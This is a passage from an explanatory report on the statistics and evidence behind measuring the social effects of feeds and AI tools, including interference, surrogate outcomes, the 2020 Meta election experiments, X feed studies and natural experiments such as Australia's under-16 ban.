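An experiment with no interference can still be too short. Most A/B tests last two weeks or less, which is usually long enough to get the direction right for the outcomes that platforms care about. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But when Facebook began sending only the most relevant notifications, people spent less time on the site at first, and after a year they spent more time on it than the control group.

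This record is only mildly reassuring about social effects because it covers visits, viewing and revenue over months. The worry is about trust or skill over many years, and even a first-year result may capture only a small part of the eventual effect. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time, partly because companies run few long experiments and stop the obviously bad ones early.

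Detecting a small effect requires a very large sample. A common rule of thumb is 16/δ² people per group, where δ is the effect divided by the outcome's standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² rounded up, where 1.96 is the cut-off for 5% significance and 0.84 is the margin added for the 80% chance of detection.) By this rule, detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires 400 people per group, and detecting one of 0.02 requires 40,000.

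If trust in elections has a standard deviation of 25 points, the news feed that lowered it by half a point a year had a first-year effect of 0.02 standard deviations. A survey with 1,000 people in each group would detect that effect only about 7% of the time, so a null result would be almost no evidence that the feed is harmless. Yet if trust follows a bell curve, the same shift moves about 0.8% of people from above the midpoint to below it, or 800,000 in a country of 100 million adults. A platform can easily record the clicks of 80,000 users, but surveying that many people about elections, and persuading them to answer again a year later, is much more expensive.

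An average can also hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose a companion chatbot raises the mood of 95% of its users by 1 point and lowers the mood of the other 5% by 19 points, so the average effect is zero. Researchers who know in advance who is vulnerable can analyse those people separately if they recruit enough of them. If the harm to the minority is 0.2 standard deviations, they need 400 vulnerable people per group by the rule of thumb, which means recruiting 8,000 per group from the general population. Researchers who don't know whom to look for may try many subgroups, and about one in twenty will show a significant effect by chance alone. Short tests also tend to include too many heavy users, as Sigerson and colleagues point out, and may entirely miss people who seldom visit.

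Once nearly everyone uses a system, there may be no unexposed group left. The few people who still avoid it are probably unusual in other ways. Researchers can ask a random group of users to stop, but those people still live among users. In the writing-tool example, quitting after full adoption would raise a person's trust score from 47.8 to 48. The experiment would again estimate only b, the effect of a person's own use, and researchers could no longer compare that result with the score of 60 in a world without the tool.

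The system may also change before the study ends. Ionescu and colleagues note that frequent updates make it unclear which version a study has evaluated and whether the findings still apply. Long trials are possible where the treatment is fairly stable. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial of data-driven student advising, which raised graduation rates at Georgia State University by 7 percentage points. In a chatbot trial of that length, the model being tested would almost certainly be replaced before the trial ended.

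### Randomising whole communities

The most direct remedy for interference is to randomise groups of people who affect one another, such as towns, schools or sets of competing sellers. If everyone in a treated town gets the writing tool and nobody in a control town does, the comparison includes the effects of both people's own use and their neighbours' use.

Holtz and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment at once on Airbnb to measure how many bookings hosts lost when the company charged them higher fees. They grouped listings into clusters that were likely to compete for the same guests. In a quarter of the clusters, they randomised the fee separately for each listing, and in the rest they randomised it for the whole cluster. The listing-by-listing experiment implied a loss of 0.345 bookings per listing. The estimate from randomising by cluster was 19.76% smaller, at about 0.28. Guests who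 avoided a listing with a higher fee could book a rival in the control group, so the listing-by-listing experiment overstated the loss that a fee rise for everyone would cause.

Clusters are rarely completely separate. Some guests will compare listings in different clusters, so interference accounted for at least a fifth of the Airbnb estimate. Towns share national media, employers and the internet. People in a control town would still receive messages from users of the writing tool elsewhere, so the measured effect would fall between b and b + c. For an effect on a national election or a country's courts, the smallest separate cluster may be the whole country.

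Randomising by cluster also reduces statistical power, because people in the same town tend to be alike. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people measured in each cluster and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. With 1,000 people per town and a ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is about 21, so the 40,000 people required per group become about 840,000, in about 840 towns. Surveying 100 people per town instead lowers the number of people per group to about 120,000 but raises the number of towns to about 1,200.

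A large spillover would be much easier to find. A 12-point loss of trust would probably show up with a handful of towns in each group. Effects are harder to detect when they are small or when there are few clusters. Vaid's network experiment had 9,167 agents but only 12 networks. Cheating reached 34% in networks with randomly arranged links and 26% in those where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, but Vaid cautions that the design had little power to detect such a difference.

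Another design, the switchback, turns a feature on and off for an entire market at random times. It needs no boundary between groups. But it works badly when the effects of one period carry over into the next, as Holtz and colleagues point out, and cumulative effects carry over by definition.

### Long holdouts

A holdout makes an experiment longer by keeping a random group of users on the old version for months or years. Facebook once gave some users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that penalise clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. On the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more advertisements were in some cases more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

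Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, but companies run few of them. Holdouts are expensive to maintain, and they deny some users changes that the company believes are improvements. Platforms mostly reserve them for their most important changes, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary ones. In many holdouts the new version also keeps changing, so the final gap reflects a series of updates and it is hard to tell which one mattered.

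A holdout does not remove interference, because the people in it still read posts by writers who have adapted to the new algorithm and vote in the same elections as everyone else. If 1% of people go without the writing tool for ten years, comparing them with the other 99% gives a ten-year estimate of b.

### Surrogate outcomes

Instead of waiting for a long-term outcome, researchers can predict it from a surrogate, a short-term outcome that stands in for it, as tumour size does for survival in cancer trials. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one prediction. It uses an experiment to measure how the treatment changes the surrogates, and older records of other people to estimate how the surrogates relate to the long-term outcome.

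In the simplest version, the researcher multiplies each short-term effect by its link to the long-term outcome and adds the results. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. The predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6 percentage points.

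Athey and colleagues checked the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s, for which they had nine years of results. In Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict this figure from the early ones, using records from three other places to link early employment, earnings and welfare receipt to later employment.

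| Quarters of data used | Average effect on employment so far | Prediction from surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With a year and a half of data, the surrogate prediction was close to the true effect, while assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate nearly twice the true effect. With data from only one quarter, the surrogate prediction missed most of the effect.

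The method requires random assignment or an equivalent, and two further assumptions. The treatment must affect the long-term outcome only through the surrogates, and the relationship between surrogates and outcome must be the same in the older records as in the experiment. Athey and colleagues illustrate how the method can fail with an example from online advertising. If earlier adverts were informative, people who clicked were often interested in buying, so clicks predicted sales. A clickbait advert raises clicks without creating any interest in buying, so a forecast based on the old relationship overestimates sales.

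According to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), treatments commonly act through channels that the surrogates miss. Researchers cannot check for this directly if no dataset contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that when an outcome has no fixed range, the data are consistent with an effect of any size unless there is some limit on how large the missed part could be. On Pandora, several methods that relied on non-experimental data gave biased estimates of the long-term effect when checked against a 21-month experiment, and some had the wrong sign.

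Surrogates learned from earlier long experiments are more trustworthy, but a company needs at least as many of those experiments as there are surrogates in its index. A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once people start optimizing for it. One workshop participant described a platform that finds that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60 days, and then sends a notification every 7 days.

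These problems are worse for slow social effects. Researchers followed earlier job trainees for nine years, but nobody has yet spent twenty years in a society full of chatbots, so there are no older records to learn from about what early changes in trust or skill lead to. The prediction also starts from an ordinary comparison between treated and untreated people. That comparison gives −0.2 for the writing tool, and even a perfect surrogate would only forecast how that 0.2-point difference develops.

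## What have experiments on social media feeds found?

Researchers have run experiments on the political effects of social media since at least 2010, usually by randomising individual users. These experiments estimate the effect of a person's own feed (b in the writing-tool example) while friends, journalists and politicians keep using the platform as before. Researchers most often report the effect on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. A common measure is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

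### The 2020 election studies

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with outside academics to run experiments on its platforms Facebook and Instagram. Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say on the analysis. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence (quoted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

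Guess and colleagues (2023) tested the popular proposal to remove algorithmic ranking. They recruited US adults through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group saw the newest posts first, and the rest kept the usual ranking. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher for this group, while the share of uncivil content was almost halved. Like-minded sources supplied 48.1% of what they saw, compared with 53.7% in the other group. Surveys showed no significant difference between the groups in affective polarization, polarization over policy issues, knowledge of the election or political participation.

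Other changes to the feed had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of the 23,377 Facebook users in their study. This had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. Another team removed reshared posts, which lowered the share of untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5% but did not detectably change polarization. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on attitudes either.

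The researchers offered several explanations. Politics and news make up only a small part of what people see on Facebook, and three months may be too short. People on the chronological feed also saw posts from friends whose own feeds were still algorithmic. This exposure is a case of interference, so the comparison could understate the algorithm's effect.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, studied the effect of leaving the platform entirely instead of changing the feed. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a random 27% $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and paid the others $25 to deactivate for one week. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of about five more weeks away.

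Without Facebook, people's political participation fell by 0.167 standard deviations, mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Turnout did not change significantly, and the results rule out an effect of more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. Knowledge of recent news fell by 0.098 standard deviations. People without Facebook also seemed slightly better at recognising misinformation, though this result was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

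Affective polarization fell by 0.031 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.062), which was also not significant after the correction. Allcott and colleagues compare this with an average rise of 0.021 standard deviations a year in the United States since 1978. The estimate therefore equals about a year and a half of the national trend, but the true effect could be close to zero.

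The most consequential estimate is that leaving Facebook lowered net votes for Donald Trump by the equivalent of 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden. An effect of that size could decide a close election, but the estimate narrowly missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance. They also point out that opinions of Trump hardly changed. Based on the usual link between opinion and voting, the change in opinion would account for less than a third of the estimated change in votes.

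These figures describe an unusual group. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and only 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate. The experiment also compares using Facebook with whatever people did instead. In a subgroup whose phone use the researchers tracked, other social media and news apps took up about a quarter of the time people normally spent on Facebook. The experiment cannot show what would happen if everybody left, since news organisations might then change what they cover.

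In an earlier, smaller experiment, people who left Facebook for a month before the 2018 midterm elections did become less polarized on policy issues, by 0.10 standard deviations. Matthew Gentzkow, who worked on both studies, suggests in an article by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that Facebook adds little during a presidential campaign because people already hear so much about politics. A study of the 2022 French presidential election, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, supports the less disputed findings. People who left Facebook knew less about the news but felt slightly better. Across the available experiments, the average gain in well-being was 0.05 standard deviations.

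### Facebook's emergency measures

A comparison with "the algorithm" is hard to interpret if the algorithm changes during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's feed around the 2020 election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these "break-glass" measures, which altered the feed of their control group. The exact effects and timing of most of these measures are still not public.

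Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. This period covers slightly more than half of the chronological feed experiment. In that experiment, users on the algorithmic feed saw a 40.9% smaller share of untrustworthy content than those on the chronological feed, a difference that Guess and colleagues attributed to the algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the measures may explain a considerable part of it.

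A rough calculation suggests that the measures don't explain the whole difference between the feeds. Suppose they cut the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed. Without them, the algorithmic feed's share would still have been about 22% lower than the chronological feed's (0.591/0.76 = 0.78). However, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of misinformation after the election could have hidden a larger effect of the measures.

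Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Neil Malhotra, a co-author, says in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that the research applies only to the algorithms in use in autumn 2020. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it weakens the paper's broader suggestion that algorithms may not be the root cause of rising polarization. The polarization result compares a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily made more cautious, and it could have been different in an ordinary month.

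The political scientist Kevin Munger argues that the experiments described a kind of social media that was already disappearing by the time the results came out in 2023, because TikTok had popularised feeds that depend much less on whom a person follows.

### Reranking X without its cooperation

Researchers no longer need a platform's permission to change its feed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) describes a browser extension that Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote to intercept a participant's feed on X, formerly Twitter, and reorder it in about three seconds. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

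Piccardi and colleagues reranked participants' feeds for seven days in the summer of 2024, after three days without changes. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about 10.6% of what participants saw before the reranking. One experiment, with 727 people, moved flagged posts far down the treatment group's feeds. A parallel experiment, with 529 people, added flagged posts to the treatment group's feeds.

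People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects may be much smaller, but the evidence is stronger because two separate experiments found effects in opposite directions, as predicted. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with at least three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization. Anger and sadness, reported in short surveys inside the feed, also changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100, but the difference was no longer significant in the survey after the experiment.

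The two effects were almost equal, even though the first treatment reduced exposure to flagged posts by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%. Adding hostile posts may therefore have a larger effect than removing the same number, but the comparison isn't exact because the added posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's own politics.

The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so the effect may have lasted only days. All the participants were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and already saw a fair amount of politics there. The experiment shows that changing someone's feed for a week can alter their feelings about the other party, at least briefly. It does not estimate the effect of X's own algorithm, because neither treatment turned that algorithm off.

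### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's own algorithm in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026). In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that also showed posts from other accounts. The researchers randomly assigned US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study.

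About a quarter of the participants had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers had two experiments, one on people starting to use the algorithm and one on people giving it up.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative views on policy and current events (index) | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02, not significant |
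| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 percentage points | −1.0, not significant |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 percentage points | −0.8, not significant |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 percentage points | +0.2, not significant |
| Partisanship and affective polarization (index) | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |

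If the effects were symmetric, switching the algorithm off would have moved the first index by about −0.12. It didn't, and a small sample doesn't explain why, because the switching-off experiment had three times as many participants as the switching-on experiment.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. They recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. The algorithmic feed showed 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts than the chronological feed. It also showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who gave up the algorithmic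 feed kept following the accounts they had found while using it, so they kept seeing much of the same political content.

In the stock model, the effect therefore fades slowly, because the list of followed accounts preserves it. If an experiment finds no change after a few weeks without the algorithm, the algorithm may never have had an effect, or its effect may outlast the experiment. The same ambiguity affects the 2020 studies, whose participants had been using Facebook's algorithm before the researchers replaced it. In a letter to *Science*, Solomon Messing of New York University noted that Facebook's recommendations of friends, pages and groups may polarize the network of connections, and reordering the feed leaves those connections in place.

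Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it and may differ from everyone else. They were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to it. Assigning new users to a feed at random when they open their accounts would remove this problem.

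The direction of the effect is specific to X in 2023. Republicans and independents seem to account for nearly all of it, and a platform with other owners or users might shift opinion the other way or not at all. The experiment found no effect on partisanship, but it lasted only several weeks, and the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may need much longer to shift. As with the other experiments, the estimate is for individuals and leaves out any effect on people who don't use X but hear these opinions from those who do.

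### Alternatives to ranking by engagement

Platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, comments and viewing time. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that hostile and sensational posts attract more engagement. It cites *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025), which found that Twitter users felt angry or sad while reading the political tweets recommended to them. This finding doesn't show whether those feelings last or change attitudes, or what a different ranking would do.

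Stray and colleagues tested five alternatives, three of which they chose through a competition among researchers. Their browser extension changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The final sample had 9,386 people, including 2,729 in a control group.

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
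- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that defied the usual image of Democrats or Republicans.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected people in both parties to value.
- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with a range of political views.

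Averaged over all five, the changes reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, about as much as the national trend changes it in two and a half years. This was partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Trust in other people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The changes had no detectable effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other party, well-being or knowledge of the news.

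By the rule of thumb for sample size, detecting an effect of 0.027 would take about 22,000 people per group. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they compared each person's answers with that person's earlier ones, which removes much of the ordinary variation between people. The result is only just significant, and only two of the five rankings, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042) and "Add News" (0.044), had significant effects separately. All five estimates pointed towards less polarization, but they are not independent because they share a control group.

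People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. A platform that adopted Add News might therefore reduce hostility between the parties but make its users less satisfied.

Stray and colleagues believe that six months was long enough for the effects to settle, because users usually adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. That is plausible for how people use a platform, but their political attitudes may take longer to settle. They also expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects than their experiment did. The extension did not work on phones, where most people use social media. If a whole platform rewarded constructive posts, users would pass on less hostile material, and politicians and journalists might write differently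 to reach an audience. The experiment did not measure these wider effects, so their benefit is still a prediction.

### How to read a null result

When the first 2020 studies appeared, Meta's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, presented them as further evidence that the main features of Meta's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarization, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). Critics argued in one Tech Policy Press essay that the new results did not outweigh the older evidence that had raised concern, and in another that a chronological feed was never a sensible alternative to test.

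The null and positive results are closer than this argument suggests. Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 standard deviations and the prosocial rankings reduced it by 0.027, yet people cite the first as a null result and the second as a success. The labels differ because of statistical precision and the researchers' significance thresholds. In both studies, b was about 0.03 standard deviations for a change that affected one person for a few weeks or months, though the most effective single ranking reached 0.044. The main disagreement is about what effects of this size imply for a country where nearly everyone has used these platforms for years.

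One reading is that feeds have little effect on politics. Attitudes towards parties are stable, people get political information from many other sources, and even removing an entire platform hardly changes those attitudes. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* connects such findings to the "minimal effects" tradition in communication research, which holds that media seldom change people's minds much. Malhotra adds that people who lose an engaging feed may find equally polarizing material on cable television or other websites.

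Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, argues in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that the 2020 experiments would have found little effect whether or not social media has increased polarization. Cunningham says they reduced a person's exposure to political content on Facebook by 15% for a month and a half, without changing what that person's friends and family saw. Facebook had already cut back on partisan content by then. After roughly adjusting for these differences, Cunningham estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times the measured effect.

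Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years. If the growth was steady, roughly 0.55 of that came in the two decades since social media arrived. A multiplier of 20 would turn an effect of 0.03 standard deviations into 0.6, enough to account for all the growth in that period. With a multiplier of 10, the effect would account for about half of the growth, and with no multiplier, about a twentieth. Nobody has measured the multiplier, so the experiments are compatible with all three possibilities.

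One experiment has directly measured how much spillovers can add, though for voting rather than hostility. In 2010, researchers randomised messages encouraging 61 million Facebook users to vote. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, the messages brought about 60,000 more people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their close friends, making the full effect nearly six times the direct one. A message about voting may spread between friends more easily than a feeling about a party, so we can't assume the same ratio for hostility, but the result shows that a large multiplier is possible.

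Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media is the main cause of American polarization. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 has been among people without internet access. A reader can therefore agree that the experiments were too small to settle the question and still think that social media has probably had little effect on polarization.

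To show that feeds matter little, researchers would need to find that the effect stays near 0.03 standard deviations when whole communities change feeds together and when the change lasts for years. They would also need to find that new users assigned to an algorithmic feed from their first day end up no different from those assigned to a chronological one. To show that the experiments miss a large effect, researchers would need to find that the effect grows in at least one of these tests by enough to explain a substantial share of the national trend.

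The community test would be feasible if spillovers were large. If they tripled the effect, to 0.09 standard deviations, the test would need about 6,000 people across 60 towns in each group, according to the rules of thumb for sample size and assuming that people within a town are as similar as in the earlier example. But a browser extension reaches only the volunteers who install it, so changing the feeds of whole towns would require the platform's cooperation.

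## What can population data and natural experiments show?

Sometimes a whole community starts or stops using a system without a researcher arranging it, as when a company launches in one city before another or a government bans a product for one age group. Such an event is a natural experiment if it separates exposed from unexposed groups roughly as a randomised trial would. Because neighbours, classmates and competitors are exposed together, the comparison can include the effects these people have on one another, which an experiment on individual users misses.

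The usual method is difference-in-differences. The researcher measures the exposed and unexposed groups before and after the event, then subtracts the unexposed group's change from the exposed group's. Suppose the AI writing tool from the earlier example reaches everyone in one town and nobody in another, and a national scandal lowers trust by 2 points in both. The subtraction removes that 2-point drop from the estimate of the tool's effect.

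| | Trust before | Trust after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town with the tool | 60 | 45.8 | −14.2 |
| Town without the tool | 55 | 53 | −2.0 |
| Difference | | | −12.2 |

An estimate of the tool's effect from the first town alone would include the scandal's 2 points. Comparing the towns only afterwards would give 7.2 points, which is too low because the second town had less trust to begin with. The difference between the two towns' changes is 12.2 points, which is b + c, the tool's full effect.

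This works only if trust in the two towns would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the tool. Researchers usually check whether the groups followed similar trends before the event, but that can't rule out a separate shock at the same time. If a factory in the first town closed in the month the tool arrived and lowered trust by another 3 points, the calculation would count those points as part of the tool's effect.

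Interference from users elsewhere would make the estimate too small, as in experiments that randomise whole towns. When places become exposed at different times, the overall estimate is a weighted sum of many two-group comparisons, and *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) explains that the direction of the bias is then much harder to predict. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) proposes comparing adopters with people who never adopt but have similar exposure through others, which requires enough such people. ChatGPT became available in most countries on the same day, 30 November 2022, so researchers have mostly compared websites, proteins or occupations that AI affects to different degrees.

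### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook reached US colleges at different times between its start at Harvard in February 2004 and its opening to the general public in September 2006 (Medical Xpress, 2022). In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined these dates with data on students' mental health. They found that Facebook's arrival at a college worsened students' mental health, and that more students reported that poor mental health had impaired their academic performance. Further evidence suggested that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

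Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges with and without access to Facebook, whether or not each student had joined. Their estimates therefore include any effect on students who stayed off Facebook and perhaps felt left out. The Times of Israel's *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says* reports the increases as 7% for depression and 20% for anxiety, but attributes them to students who had an account.

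The first colleges to get Facebook included Harvard, Columbia, Stanford and Yale. If their students were already happier or unhappier than others, that would not bias the result, because the method subtracts starting levels. The result would be biased if mental health at these colleges had been about to worsen faster than at other colleges for another reason, such as growing academic pressure. The staggered launch makes this less likely, since the other cause would have had to reach each group of colleges at about the same time as Facebook.

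This result could be consistent with the deactivation experiments, in which people who left Facebook felt only slightly better. Those people left while their friends stayed, whereas the college study estimates the effect of a whole campus joining. Facebook was also a very different product at the time. It had no news feed until September 2006, so a feed-ranking algorithm cannot have caused the harm. Anyone could join after that month, so the natural experiment lasted at most two and a half years.

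### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Australia has created a natural experiment by restricting access to social media rather than expanding it. Since 10 December 2025, major platforms including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Teenagers just over the age limit are an obvious comparison group.

Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a University of Newcastle study that followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the ban until three months after it began. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. About 15–19% reported using a fake account, and 9–29% had used someone else's. Daily use stayed the same among 12–13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14–15-year-olds and rose among those over 16.

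After the ban, use fell slightly among 14–15-year-olds but rose among older teenagers. A difference-in-differences analysis uses the older group's rise to estimate how the younger group's use would have changed without the ban, so the estimated effect is larger than the slight fall. This assumes that use would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. It might not have, because habits change quickly at that age. The ban may also have affected the older teenagers, if their younger friends became harder to reach.

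Australia's internet regulator, eSafety, found much the same in its own study. Account ownership fell from 52% to 42%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). But Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that most children aged 10 to 15 were using social media as often in March as before the ban, and that their parents knew less about it. eSafety blamed the platforms' weak age checks. Children's use of chatbots did not change significantly, according to Holt's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026), so there was no sign that they had turned to chatbots instead.

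These results measure enforcement and provide almost no evidence yet about whether social media harms children. Suppose giving up an account improves a child's well-being by 0.1 standard deviations. If only one child in ten gives one up, the average improves by 0.01, and by the rule of thumb for sample size, a study would need 160,000 children per group to detect it. The average could improve more if leaving also helped the children's friends, but most of those friends are still on social media. If a later evaluation finds no improvement in mental health, the reason may be that too few children left.

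Better evidence could come from other countries. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye are moving towards similar laws. If the laws start on different dates and platforms enforce them more strictly, researchers could compare countries as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges.

### Questions that people stopped asking in public

When a programmer asks a chatbot a question instead of posting it on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, other people can't read the answer. This loss to others is an externality, and it accumulates as fewer people add to the public record.

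Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, found that weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. To separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes, they compared Stack Overflow with four platforms for which they expected ChatGPT to be a weaker substitute: its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two sites for mathematics questions. Relative to these, posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6%. This is well below the raw fall of a third, probably in part because it averages over the early weeks, when the decline had barely begun. If ChatGPT also drew some questions away from the comparison sites, the estimate is too low. A 2024 version of the study put the fall at 25%.

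Votes on the remaining posts did not change significantly, which is some evidence that the decline was not limited to poor questions. Later work suggests that easier questions disappeared first. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) studied questions from 2020 to 2025 and found that the decline was concentrated in easier topics and in those where Stack Overflow already had plenty of data. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites similar findings that the largest drops were in the most widely used programming languages and that the remaining questions were more complex and better documented.

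The falls were largest where ChatGPT had the most material to learn from, which is evidence that it caused them. A general loss of interest in the site would not obviously produce this pattern. The pattern also makes the loss look less serious, since another version of a common beginner's question adds little to the public record. The loss would be more serious if beginners who never join the site would have gone on to answer the hard questions.

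The effect does not seem to extend to online help in general. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities where people ask factual questions with control communities and ruled out any decline larger than 3.4%. An earlier study of Reddit advice communities reported an 8.3% decline.

The choice of study period can change the result of such comparisons. In June to August 2023, many Reddit communities restricted posting to protest against new charges for access to the site's data. The gap between the question communities and their controls jumped to 0.34 log points, or about 40%, and rose again in early 2024 after Reddit licensed its data to Google. Averaging over those months could have led researchers to attribute the effects of the protest to ChatGPT. The Reddit researchers avoided this by ending their main comparison before the protest.

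### Narrower or wider science

Scientists may face a similar conflict between private gain and shared knowledge. If AI makes some topics much easier to study, each scientist may do well by choosing one of those, while fewer people explore the rest. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 41.3 million research papers. They trained a language model to recognise papers that had used AI, and checked its labels against experts’ labels. The model scored 0.875, where 1 means it found every such paper with no false alarms.

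Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, receive 4.85 times as many citations and become research leaders 1.4 years earlier, according to the University of Chicago, where one of the study's researchers works. But AI adoption narrows the range of topics they study by 4.63% and reduces scientists' engagement with one another's work by 22%.

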